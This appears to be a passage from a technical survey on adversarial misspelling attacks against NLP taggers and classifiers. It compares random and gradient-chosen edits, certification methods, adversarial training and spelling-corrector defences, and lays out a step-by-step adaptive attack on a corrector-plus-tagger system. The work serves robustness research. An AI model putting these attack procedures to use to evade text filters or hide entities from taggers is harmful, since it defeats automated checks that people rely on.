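The random seed used in training can noticeably change a model's score. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, retrained a published named-entity recogniser 86 times, changing only the seed. Its F1 on clean CoNLL-2003 text ranged from 89.99 to 91.00. Another model with a lower published score had a higher median F1 over 41 runs.

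Scores are even less stable on misspelled text. Over three training runs, the F1 of the main study's undefended name-finder had a standard deviation of 0.24 on clean text, 1.92 on chosen misspellings and 4.07 on random ones. A two-point gap, which would be large on clean text, is weak evidence of a real difference on text with random misspellings.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues check differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two taggers disagree about the correct answer. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) gives the formula:

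$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* is the number of items that only the second model gets right, and *c* is the number that only the first gets right. If the models were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. With *b* = 120 and *c* = 80, the result is 7.6, which is significant at the 5% level.

The test assumes that the items are independent. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, warns that neighbouring words often aren't, and one misspelling can cause several errors. If every disagreement in the example came as a pair of adjacent words, there would be only 60 and 40 separate events, and the result would be 3.6, just short of significant.

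McNemar's test also doesn't test F1, which isn't a simple count of right and wrong items. In *Appendix* (2018), a list of recommended tests, Dror and Reichart suggest resampling or permutation tests for F1 and for tagging accuracy. A permutation test randomly swaps the two taggers' outputs many times and records how often the gap in F1 is at least as large as the observed gap. Swapping whole sentences keeps related errors together. The CoNLL-2003 organisers drew 250 random samples of whole sentences to estimate the uncertainty in each F1. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) compared part-of-speech taggers' accuracy sentence by sentence.

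Even a sound test on two trained taggers compares only those two taggers. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) argues that such a test can't establish which training method is better. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues partly deal with this by running each method three times, testing every run of one method against every run of the other, and calling a result significant only if all nine tests agree. But those nine tests rest on just six trained taggers. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would still beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time. With five runs each, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

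## How much worse chosen misspellings are than random ones

Random misspellings alone cause most of the F1 loss that the full-access attack causes. The table shows the F1 that Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues report for their undefended taggers on the three versions of the test text. Every misspelling is an inserted letter. The last column is the loss from random misspellings divided by the loss from chosen ones.

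| Task | Original | Random | Full access | Random loss as a share of full-access loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 91.72 | 52.23 | 39.01 | 75% |
| Chunks, English | 91.97 | 73.14 | 66.04 | 73% |
| Parts of speech, English | 95.83 | 83.11 | 78.04 | 72% |
| Parts of speech, Thai | 93.98 | 78.10 | 75.05 | 84% |
| Parts of speech, German | 99.07 | 75.85 | 71.59 | 84% |

For names, random letters lower F1 by 39.5 points, and choosing the letters lowers it by another 13.2. The second drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. If the score on random misspellings had been one standard deviation (4.07 points) higher or lower, random letters would have accounted for 67% or 83% of the total drop. In the other four tasks, the standard deviations are all below one point, and choosing the letters lowers the score by a further 3.1 to 7.1 points.

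The part-of-speech scores include words too short to misspell, so dividing the drop in F1 by the share of misspelled words gives a fairer comparison between languages. This assumes the extra errors fall on the misspelled words, which is roughly true for this task.

| Language | Words misspelled | Extra errors per 100 misspelled words, random | Extra errors per 100 misspelled words, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
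| English | 53% | 24 | 33 |
| Thai | 47% | 34 | 41 |
| German | 56% | 41 | 49 |

Choosing the letter rather than picking it at random adds seven to nine errors per 100 misspelled words in all three languages. In the first table, the effect looks much smaller in Thai than in English (3.1 points against 5.1), partly because fewer Thai words are long enough to misspell.

### What the difference measures

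The random and chosen letters go into the same words, so the difference between the two scores depends only on which letter the attack adds and where. The difference would probably be larger if the attack could also choose the words.

The difference also depends on how much the effect varies between insertions in the same word. Suppose there are ten words, and each word's tag depends only on its own spelling. If three of the words are mistagged with every insertion and the other seven with none, random misspellings and the worst possible ones both cause three errors. If each word is instead mistagged with 30% of its insertions, random misspellings still cause three errors on average, but the worst possible ones cause ten.

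The English part-of-speech results look more like the first case. If the attack found a harmful insertion wherever one exists, then words that can fail do so with about 72% of their insertions on average, and choosing the insertion carefully does little more harm than choosing it at random. Alternatively, the attack may have missed many words that only a few insertions would break. We can't tell from the F1 scores which explanation is right.

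Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues take the difference as a sign that one variant of a misspelling is much more effective than the others. The scores support only the weaker claim that the average insertion does less harm than the chosen one. A word with eighty equally harmful insertions would add to the difference in the same way as a word with a single very harmful one.

For names, choosing the misspellings appears to do less harm when measured by errors on single words than by F1. Among edited words inside names, the undefended tagger mislabelled 43% of those with a random insertion and about 52% of those changed by the full-access attack. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a text that mixed all five edit types. Some of the 13-point drop in F1 must therefore have other causes, such as ordinary words that the attack turned into false names, or the rule that one wrong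 word makes the whole name count as wrong.

The shares in the first table also depend on which kinds of edit the test allows. When the study allowed all five, the share of the full-access loss that random misspellings accounted for fell from 75% to 69% for English names and rose from 84% to 90% for Thai parts of speech. A figure such as "three-quarters of the damage" therefore applies only to the tagger and test rules that produced it.

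### Several random tries

As the earlier example of ten tries illustrated, an attacker who can see the tags can simply repeat a random attack. If each try fools the model with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* independent tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.2 and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The calculation assumes that every sentence is equally easy to break, but an average success rate doesn't show whether this is true. The table compares this case with one in which half the sentences break 40% of the time and the other half never break. In both cases, the first try succeeds 20% of the time.

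| Random tries | Every sentence fails 20% of the time | Half fail 40% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

A tester can find out which case is closer by making ten randomly misspelled copies of the test text instead of one. The share of sentences that the model mislabels in at least one copy shows how much repetition helps.

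Repetition helps the attacker even more when each run returns a tag for every word. Suppose a sentence has six eligible words, each with a 20% chance of getting a wrong tag from a random insertion. One random version of the sentence causes 1.2 errors on average, and the most damaging of ten versions causes about 2.8. But the attacker can also choose a misspelling for each word separately, keeping one that produced a wrong tag in any of the ten versions. About 89% of the words will have one, so the combined sentence would contain about 5.4 errors.

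Some of those errors may disappear in the combined sentence, because each tag also depends on the neighbouring words. One more run would show how many remain. The whole attack takes eleven runs and needs only the tags, so adding it to the main experiment would have taken little extra work. Its score would probably have fallen between the random and full-access scores, possibly close to the full-access one.

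### When only a few words may change

Choosing the misspellings helps an attacker more when they can make only a few edits and want to cause one particular error. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) compared random and gradient-chosen edits to the input of a translation system that builds its words from letters. The table shows the BLEU scores from their first test, which edited every word once. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. On clean text, with slightly different settings, the system scored 37.54 for French, 31.81 for German and 26.44 for Czech.

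| Edit to every word | French, chosen | French, random | German, chosen | German, random | Czech, chosen | Czech, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
| Insert a letter | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Delete a letter | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap two letters | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

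Random edits already ruined the translations, so chosen edits could do little more harm. The gap between chosen and random edits was largest for replacements, where the attacker has many letters to choose from. Insertions offer just as many letters, but in French random insertions did nearly as much harm as chosen ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that merely lowering the score of such a fragile system is a poor way to compare attackers.

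They therefore gave the attacker the more specific goal of removing one chosen word from the translation while changing at most 20% of the characters. In one German sentence, changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" replaced the woman's name with "Rutgers" in the English output. The table compares the two methods, with character counts for successful attacks only and query counts that include failures.

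| Source language | Characters changed, gradient | Characters changed, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

Using the gradient reduced the number of edits by about three-quarters, but the two methods took about the same time because gradients need extra computation. Hiding one surname from a tagger is more like this task than like misspelling a whole text, so the 13-point difference in the main study may understate how much choosing the misspellings helps someone hide one name with one or two typing errors.

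Evidence from name-finding is less clear. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) compares five ways of choosing which words outside the names to replace: at random, by gradients, by part of speech, by grammatical links to a name, and by noun phrases near a name. Replacing five words per sentence lowered the F1 of a BERT model by roughly 10% to 20%. Gradient and random choice did the most damage, and choosing by part of speech usually did the least.

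Random choice also made the sentences less similar to the originals, so some of its success may come from larger changes in meaning. A CoNLL-2003 test sentence has only about eleven words and punctuation marks outside names, so two methods that each choose five of them will often choose some of the same words. A comparison with one or two replacements tests the choice better, and the grammatical method also did well there. Chen and colleagues left out misspellings because a spelling corrector can often repair them, so their results are evidence only about which words to change.

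When an attack may misspell only a few words, a gradient can also pick the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that 98.9% of the words their gradient method ranked as most important in CoNLL-2003 were outside names, compared with 83.2% of all words. An attacker who followed this ranking would hardly ever misspell a name, yet in the SeqAttack experiment described earlier, letting the attack misspell names raised its attack rate from 27% to 78%. Jin and colleagues had to alter the word vectors before ranking to bring the share of words outside names down to 81.3%.

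With the correction, the attack rate was 36% when the attack could replace at most one word, 45% with up to two, and the 54% mentioned earlier with up to three. The first word accounted for most of that 54%, so which word the attack replaces first matters a lot.

### An experiment that would compare levels of access

The main study compared full access to the model with no access. It didn't test an attack that uses only the model's outputs, so its results don't show how much the gradients help an attacker who can already see the tags or probabilities.

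To find out, a tester could vary only what the attacker sees. Each attack would use the same trained taggers, sentences, candidate sets, edit limit and goal, such as maximizing the number of wrong tags. The tester would run each of the attacks below with budgets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs per sentence, skipping any budget too small for the attack to start.

| Attack | What the attacker uses |
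|---|---|
| One random misspelling per word | Nothing |
| Random versions, keeping the misspellings that caused errors | Tags |
| Search word by word for the most harmful candidate | Tags and probabilities |
| Shortlist by gradient, then run the tagger on the shortlist | Everything |

The budget should include gradient computations, and the tester should also report the total time because these take longer than ordinary runs. Each attack needs two versions. One misspells every eligible word, which isolates the choice of misspelling. The other misspells at most two words per sentence, so the attack must also choose which words to misspell.

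Plotting F1 against the budget would then show how many runs full access saves. If the probability-based search needed 500 runs to reach the score that the gradient method reached with 50, full access would save 450 runs per sentence. Once the budget is large enough to test every candidate word by word (1,434 runs for the earlier sentence about the Asian Games), the two curves should be close. If the probability-based search still did much worse at 10,000 runs, the tester should suspect a fault in it before attributing the gap to the gradients.

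### Signs of a weak attack

The full-access score of 39.01 for names is an upper limit on the worst-case F1. The attack found a permitted set of insertions that lowers F1 that far, and a better search might find one that lowers it further. The attack could miss such a set because it handles one word at a time and aims for a high loss instead of a low F1. Several comparisons can show whether the worst-case F1 is much lower than 39.01.

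In the translation experiment, random swaps lowered the German and Czech scores slightly more than chosen swaps did, although a chosen misspelling should do at least as much harm as a random one. The attack picked an edit for each word separately from one set of gradients and never checked the edits together. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how well the gradient predicts the real increase in loss, using the best estimated replacement for every word in the German test sentences. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates put the sentences in exactly the right order. The estimates are accurate enough to be useful, but an attack that never checks them will make some poor choices.

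An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, because the first can ignore the gradients and run the output-only attack. If the full-access attack does worse, the problem is its search method. This happened with Charmer, the classifier attack described earlier, whose gradient version succeeded less often than its exact version on all five tasks.

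A larger budget should not help the model, because it still allows every text that the smaller budget allows. The same applies to a larger set of candidates, which an appendix to the main study tests by allowing all five edit types instead of insertions alone. This increases the number of candidates for "London" from 256 to 470.

| Task | Full-access F1, insertions only | Full-access F1, all five types |
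|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 39.01 | 39.53 |
| Chunks, English | 66.04 | 66.03 |
| Parts of speech, English | 78.04 | 77.31 |
| Parts of speech, Thai | 75.05 | 75.55 |

The extra candidates made almost no difference, and two of the scores rose slightly. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, and even a perfect search for the highest loss could occasionally give a higher F1. Insertions may already include nearly all the most damaging misspellings. But a search that can't find the most damaging misspellings would also give this result, so the table is a reason to test the attack further.

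The best test is to try every possible substitution on a problem small enough to allow it. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) did this for classifiers already trained on adversarial examples, comparing their accuracy under HotFlip, the gradient attack described earlier, with their accuracy under an exhaustive search of the same substitutions.

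| Classifier | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, changing letters | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Film reviews, changing words | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| News topics, changing letters | 85.5% | 81.6% |

HotFlip was nearly right for two of the classifiers and off by 49 points for the third, and the error can't be detected from HotFlip's scores alone. A classifier trained against an attack may learn to resist that attack in particular, so the error could be smaller for an undefended model.

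Attacks that compute exact losses can do much better. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, one such attack, Charmer, came within 0.2 percentage points of the result of exhaustive search in every one-edit test on four text datasets. However, the classifiers tested were small networks, and a single edit is the easiest case to search.

The same check is possible for a tagger. For the Asian Games sentence, trying every single insertion takes 1,434 runs and gives the exact worst case for one misspelled word. Trying every pair of misspelled words takes about 850,000 runs, or 14 minutes at a thousand sentences a second. A tester could run the one-word search on the whole test set and the two-word search on a sample of sentences, then measure how often the gradient attack finds an error when the exhaustive search does. An attack that fails with one word is unlikely to do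 well with six, though good results on one or two words wouldn't prove that it works equally well on six at once.

### Certified bounds

Worst-case accuracy can be no higher than the score after an attack and no lower than the score given by a certificate, the kind of guarantee mentioned earlier.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* obtains its certificates from a limit on how much one edit can matter. Let *g* be the score of the correct class minus the score of another class, and let *G* be the most that one inserted, deleted or replaced character can change this difference. The number of edits that certainly leave the correct class ahead is then

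$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{g}{G}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the correct class leads by 2.6 and one edit can change the lead by at most 1, then two edits can't reverse it. The method, called LipsLev, finds *G* by calculating how much each layer of the network can magnify a change and multiplying the results. It repeats the comparison for every other class and keeps the smallest *k*.

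The table gives the results for news topics, on which the classifier was right 74.80% of the time without any edits.

| Edits allowed | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy under exhaustive search | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | Took too long | 13.93% |

For one edit, the attack's figure almost exactly matched the result of the exhaustive search, while the certificate's was far too cautious. For two edits, the true figure could be anywhere between 13.93% and 46.47%. The certificate is much faster, taking about a hundredth of a second per text compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive search of single edits.

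Training for these guarantees also lowers accuracy. An ordinarily trained film-review classifier was right 87.2% of the time, but LipsLev could certify none of its answers. Training with a limit on *G* reduced accuracy to 66.6%, with 7.2% certified. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.7%. Certification worked better for long texts. On fake-news articles, certified accuracy for two edits was 75.33%, close to the 79.33% accuracy that remained after the attack. Tagging is likely to be harder to certify, because CoNLL-2003 sentences are short and a tag often depends mostly on one word.

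*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies a "smoothed" classifier, which combines a model's answers on many copies of a text, each with random parts deleted. Its guarantee covers every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a fixed total. Substitutions are the hardest case for its proof because each one counts as both a deletion and an insertion. Guarantees from this kind of smoothing generally hold only with high probability.

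Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit both the gradient and the second derivatives, the part of the loss that the first-order estimate leaves out. If *M* and *T* are the largest sizes these can have, and $\delta$ is the change in the input, then the change in an output *F* satisfies

$$|F(x+\delta)-F(x)|\leq\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Keeping both limits small during training gave a certified accuracy of 90.7% on one set of texts. But the edits replaced words with others that have nearby vectors, for which $\delta$ is small. A misspelling can move a word's vector much further, so the same bound would probably be too loose to certify much.

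Bouri and colleagues certified LSTM and convolutional classifiers, while LipsLev covers only convolutional ones. LipsLev doesn't extend to transformers such as BERT, partly because changing one letter can alter how a word splits into pieces and because a standard transformer has no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change.

The tagger in the main experiment has no certificate, so the only certain lower limit on its worst-case F1 for names is zero. A tester who allows only one misspelling per sentence can use exhaustive search, which is slower than a certificate but gives the exact answer and works on any tagger.

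## Testing a labeller that has been defended

A developer can defend a tagger by training it on misspelled text or by correcting the spelling before tagging. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues tried both, and both raised the scores on misspelled text by a wide margin. However, they chose new misspellings for each retrained tagger but tested the spelling corrector on misspellings chosen for a tagger without one.

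### Training on misspelled text

In adversarial training, the tagger learns from each sentence twice, once as printed and once misspelled, with the same correct tags. The main study's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{AT}=\mathcal{L}(X,y)+0.2\,\mathcal{L}(X_p,y)$$

where *X* is the printed sentence, $X_p$ is the misspelled copy and *y* is the correct tags. If the loss is 0.1 on the printed sentence and 2.0 on the copy, the total is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Despite its low weight, the copy supplies most of the total while the tagger handles it badly. The misspellings are random, and each pass through the training text uses new ones, so training needs no search.

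The training copies contain deletions, substitutions, transpositions and case changes, but no insertions. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues kept insertions for the test to see whether the training also helps against a kind of misspelling absent from it. They also cite Jayanthi and colleagues (2020), who found insertion the most effective edit against their own spelling defences. Insertion isn't entirely new to the trained tagger, though, because a substitution such as "LoQdon" puts a stray letter inside the word much as the insertion "LonQdon" does.

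The table shows the F1 of the adversarially trained taggers and how far it exceeds that of the undefended ones.

| Task | Original | Random | Full access | Gain, random | Gain, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 92.05 | 80.17 | 74.61 | 27.9 | 35.6 |
| Chunks, English | 91.83 | 83.82 | 78.94 | 10.7 | 12.9 |
| Parts of speech, English | 95.64 | 91.21 | 89.14 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Parts of speech, Thai | 94.09 | 90.04 | 86.66 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
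| Parts of speech, German | 99.05 | 92.15 | 88.43 | 16.3 | 16.8 |

For names, the training recovered about two-thirds of the F1 that the full-access attack had removed. Scores on the original text changed by at most 0.33 points. Much of the gain for names came from labelling fewer ordinary words as names. Under attack, the undefended tagger made this mistake on about 3,500 words and the trained tagger on about 430. The error rate on edited words fell from 44.69% to 16.24% in people's names, but only from 36.64% to 30.39% in organisations' names.

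An appendix gives a less favourable result for taggers trained on all five edit types and attacked with all five. The name-finder's F1 was 83.42 on random misspellings but 69.06 under the full-access attack, more than five points below the figure for insertions alone. The undefended tagger did no worse against the larger set of candidates, so a wider choice of edits may matter more once a tagger has some resistance. The training also differed, so this comparison isn't enough to settle whether that is so without also running the five-type attack on the tagger trained on four types.

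### Pair and triplet losses

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also tried to make the tagger represent a sentence and its misspelled copy in nearly the same way. They averaged the BiLSTM's output vectors over all the words in a sentence and scaled the average to length one. With $z_c$ for the clean sentence, $z_p$ for its misspelled copy and $z_r$ for a random other sentence, the two extra losses are

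$$\mathcal{L}_{pair}=\lVert z_c-z_p\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{triplet}=\max\left(0,\ \lVert z_c-z_p\rVert^2-\lVert z_c-z_r\rVert^2+0.2\right)$$

The pair loss is zero if every sentence has the same vector, so training can lower it by making all the vectors more similar. This happened in chunking, where the pair loss raised the average cosine similarity between a sentence and its misspelled copy from 0.77 to 0.85, but also raised the similarity between unrelated sentences from 0.66 to 0.81. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.) The triplet loss prevents this by requiring the misspelled copy to be closer to the original sentence than an unrelated sentence is.

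In the main test, the added losses helped only with chunking. F1 under the full-access attack was 78.94 with adversarial training alone, 80.05 with the pair loss added and 80.57 with the triplet loss. The triplet loss's gain of 1.6 points is weak evidence, because the two scores have standard deviations of 1.41 and 1.18 over three runs. For names, the pair loss lowered the score to 72.32 and the triplet loss lowered it to 74.20. When training and attack covered all five edit types, the triplet loss did better on names too (71.55 against 69.06), but with a standard deviation of 2.42.

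Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues suggest that chunking gains more because a chunk can make up a large part of a sentence. The size of the margin may be another reason. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the triplet loss is zero whenever the copy's similarity exceeds the other sentence's by at least 0.1. With adversarial training alone, the average difference was already above 0.1 in every task, which left little for the triplet loss to improve. The difference was smallest in chunking, at 0.11, and largest in Thai, at 0.34.

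### German proper nouns

Adversarial training made the German labeller much worse at tagging edited proper nouns, a common tag. Under the full-access attack, its error rate on them rose from 28.79% to 43.31%, or from about 1,260 errors to 1,890. German F1 still rose by almost 17 points because common nouns are four times as numerous, and their error rate fell from 24.38% to 7.54%. On clean text, the error rate on proper nouns fell from 4.05% to 2.33%, so neither the overall score nor a clean test would have revealed the problem.

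Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues suspect that the case changes in the training copies raised the triplet-loss tagger's error rate on proper nouns, which was 45.64%. Those changes may teach the tagger to rely less on the capitals that mark German nouns. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the pair-loss tagger trained on the same kinds of misspelling and its error rate was 27.56%, slightly better than the undefended tagger's.

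Alternatively, the trained tagger may label more of the unfamiliar capitalised words as common nouns, which would lower one error rate and raise the other. Counting the wrong tags would show whether it does, and training without case changes would test the first explanation.

### How much retraining helps in other studies

Simoncini and Spanakis retrained a tagger on chosen misspellings instead of random ones. They made 500 misspelled sentences by running DeepWordBug on the tagger's own training text, then added them to the training data. As described earlier, this lowered the attack rate only from 89% to 84%, but precision under a fresh attack rose from 52% to 73%. With 2,000 added sentences, precision reached 79% and the attack rate was still 82%. F1 on clean text stayed at about 90.

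An attacker who needs only one error per sentence can still usually cause it, which may also explain a result that seems to contradict the main study. Pruthi and colleagues retrained their BERT film-review classifier, then tried every possible single edit to find one that changed its answer. Accuracy under this attack was 45.8% without retraining, 41.0% after retraining on random edits and 47.0% after retraining on chosen edits. A review has only one label, so one wrong answer is all the attacker needs, and the search finds an edit that causes it if one exists. Pruthi and colleagues also report that their retrained models fitted the training examples well but failed on misspellings of new words.

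Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, tested two kinds of training on name-finders. The first adds the loss on a misspelled copy, as the main study does, but gives it a weight of 1 instead of 0.2. The second, stability training, never uses the correct tags for the copy. It penalises the difference between the tag probabilities for each word in the two versions:

$$D=\sum_j P(y_j\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x)}{P(y_j\mid\tilde{x})}$$

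Suppose the tagger gives "Baghdad" a 0.9 probability of being a location and 0.1 of being anything else, but gives "Bagkdad" 0.5 for each. Then *D* is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Unlike the triplet loss, *D* compares the two versions word by word, so averaging over the sentence doesn't hide a change in one word's tag.

The table shows F1 on CoNLL-2003 for the first method. The misspelled text was made by replacing words with entries from a list of misspellings. FLAIR is a language model that reads character by character.

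| Word vectors | Original, standard training | Original, with misspelled copies | Misspelled, standard training | Misspelled, with misspelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR and GloVe | 92.05 | 92.56 | 75.09 | 83.57 |
| ELMo | 92.16 | 91.85 | 70.99 | 82.33 |
| GloVe and characters | 90.26 | 90.83 | 70.91 | 79.47 |
| BERT | 90.91 | 90.84 | 65.65 | 75.44 |

Stability training gave slightly smaller gains, between 7 and 11 points on the same text. Namysl and colleagues also simulated the errors of OCR software, which turns scanned pages into text. Training on the measured pattern of OCR errors was at best slightly better than training on uniformly random insertions, deletions and substitutions. This supports the main study's finding that the training edits need not match the test exactly. Belinkov and Bisk, however, had found that translation improved only with training on the same kind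 of errors as in the test. NAT includes no tests with misspellings chosen to fool the tagger, so its gains can be compared only with the main study's random column.

The term "adversarial training" also covers a method that uses no misspellings. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, shifted the vectors of words and letters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trained on the result. The shifted vectors need not match any possible spelling. Accuracy on clean English news rose from 97.54% to 97.58%, but accuracy on words that never appeared in the training text, as most misspellings don't, fell from 92.25% to 92.01%. The drop is about eight words, so it gives no sign that the method would help with misspellings such as "Bagkdad".

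More recent papers propose more efficient ways to train. *Small Data, Big Noise* fine-tunes language models on selected single-character edits. *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction* (2025) is closer to name-finding and covers three tasks that extract facts from text. It uses language models to generate the altered text and repeatedly picks training examples with a high loss. Training on 15% of the data this way raised scores by an average of 7.5% relative to their starting values. The alterations go well beyond spelling, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect on misspelled words.

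### Correcting the spelling first

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues' second defence is a spelling corrector based on an algorithm by Peter Norvig. Programming Praxis' *A Statisticle Speling Korrecter* (2009) explains that the algorithm leaves a word unchanged if it is in the word list. Otherwise the algorithm picks the most frequent listed word one edit away or, failing that, two edits away. If it finds neither, it returns the word unchanged.

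The table shows F1 when the corrector processes the misspelled text before the tagger does.

| Task | Undefended tagger, random | Undefended tagger, full access | Trained tagger, random | Trained tagger, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 86.35 | 83.95 | 88.21 | 88.39 |
| Chunks, English | 87.34 | 86.47 | 87.88 | 87.02 |
| Parts of speech, English | 92.95 | 93.29 | 93.14 | 94.06 |
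| Parts of speech, Thai | 93.42 | 92.87 | 94.24 | 94.33 |
| Parts of speech, German | 96.12 | 94.99 | 96.76 | 95.90 |

The corrector alone beat adversarial training on names, recovering about 85% of the lost F1. The test suits it unusually well because every misspelling is exactly one edit from the original, and the corrector tries single edits first. It can correct "Lonqdon", for example, just by deleting the *q*.

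The study gives no scores for clean text after correction, so we don't know how much accuracy the defence loses there. The loss could be large for names. "Ekeus", the name in the CoNLL-2003 example sentence, is one deletion from "ekes", ignoring the capital. A corrector whose list contains the verb but not the name could replace the correctly spelled name with the verb. Namysl and colleagues also tried a spell-checking step, which brought no benefit and lowered accuracy on the original text.

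The trained name-finder scored slightly higher on the chosen misspellings than on the random ones, 88.39 against 88.21, but the difference is well within the standard deviation of 0.99. The trained tagger for English parts of speech also scored higher on the chosen misspellings, 94.06 against 93.14. That difference is less likely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations were only 0.18 and 0.01. As in the translation experiment, a higher score on chosen misspellings than on random ones is a sign of a weak attack.

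This is probably because the attack selected each misspelling for its effect on the tagger alone, and the corrector then changed most of them back. Once "Lonqdon" is "London" again, it no longer matters how harmful "Lonqdon" would have been. The selected misspellings may even be a little easier to correct, perhaps because the attack tends to select strings unlike any real word. Counting the words the corrector restored in each text would show whether they are easier to correct.

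### Attacking the corrector and the tagger together

An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system. In the notation used earlier for the full-access attack, with *K* for the corrector, the attacker now wants

$$\hat{x}^{*}=\underset{\hat{x}\in C}{\arg\max}\;\mathcal{L}\big(K(x_1,\dots,\hat{x},\dots,x_n)\big)$$

The main study left out *K* when it chose the misspellings. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, calls examples chosen this way "oblivious" and those made against the whole system "full". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same criticism of many evaluations of defences for current language models.

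Norvig's rule gives an attacker several openings:

| Original | Misspelling | Result of correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| though | through | through | The list contains the misspelling |
| Frank | Franck | France, if it is the most frequent neighbour | "France" is also one edit away |
| Ekeus | Ekxeus | Another word, or no change | The list lacks the original |

The first case is a doubtful success, because the misspelling is itself a word. The second turns a person into a country, although anyone reading "Franck" would still see a person. An adaptive search will find many doubtful cases like the first, so the filters and human checks described earlier matter more here.

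For the main study's system, the test could run as follows:

1. Fix the corrector, the tagger and the rules for edits.
2. List a word's candidates and pass each one through the corrector.
3. Run the tagger on the sentence once for each different result, and keep the misspelling with the highest loss.
4. Repeat this for the remaining words.
5. Score the sentence again with the random misspellings and with those from the old attack, and keep the version that causes the most errors.

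The search needs no gradient, so it still works when the corrector looks words up in a list, which a gradient can't pass through. If the 256 insertions for "London" lead to only four different corrections, the tagger has to run only four times instead of 256. This shortcut works because Norvig's rule treats each word separately. A corrector that uses context may also correct neighbouring words differently, so the tester would have to compare whole corrected sentences.

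Step 5 follows *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which recommends taking the best attack on each example instead of the best attack on average. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 sentences, and only ten of those sentences are the same, an attacker who can use both breaks 70. The step also guarantees that the final attack causes at least as many errors as random misspellings, so a reversal like the one above should disappear. The paper also requires a new adaptive attack whenever the developer changes the defence.

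Following these steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that a tester has to tailor the attack to each defence.

A fixed set of misspellings is still useful for comparing models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses one set of text with typing errors to compare ways of training language models, and states that this isn't an adaptive attack. Testing every model on the same set keeps the comparison fair but doesn't measure the worst case for any of them.

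### Word recognition and sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector for adversarial misspellings and attacked it together with the classifier behind it. The corrector is a BiLSTM word recogniser that predicts the intended word from its first letter, its last letter, counts of the letters between them, and the rest of the sentence. Swapping two inner letters therefore doesn't change the recogniser's input. With the best version of the recogniser, the film-review classifier's accuracy under chosen swaps was 88.3%, the same as with no attack.

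The recogniser can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary, so Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling a word it fails to recognise. They could leave it as written, pass it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace it with the neutral word "a". They expected that the number of wrong words wouldn't be all that mattered, and also measured sensitivity, the share of different outputs that an attacker can produce:

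$$S=\text{average of }\frac{\text{number of different outputs}}{\text{number of misspellings tried}}$$

If 200 misspellings of a word lead to ten different outputs, the sensitivity for that word is 0.05. When sensitivity is low, an attacker has few ways to influence the classifier. The table shows results for all edit types together, including the BERT classifier's accuracy under the most harmful single edit.

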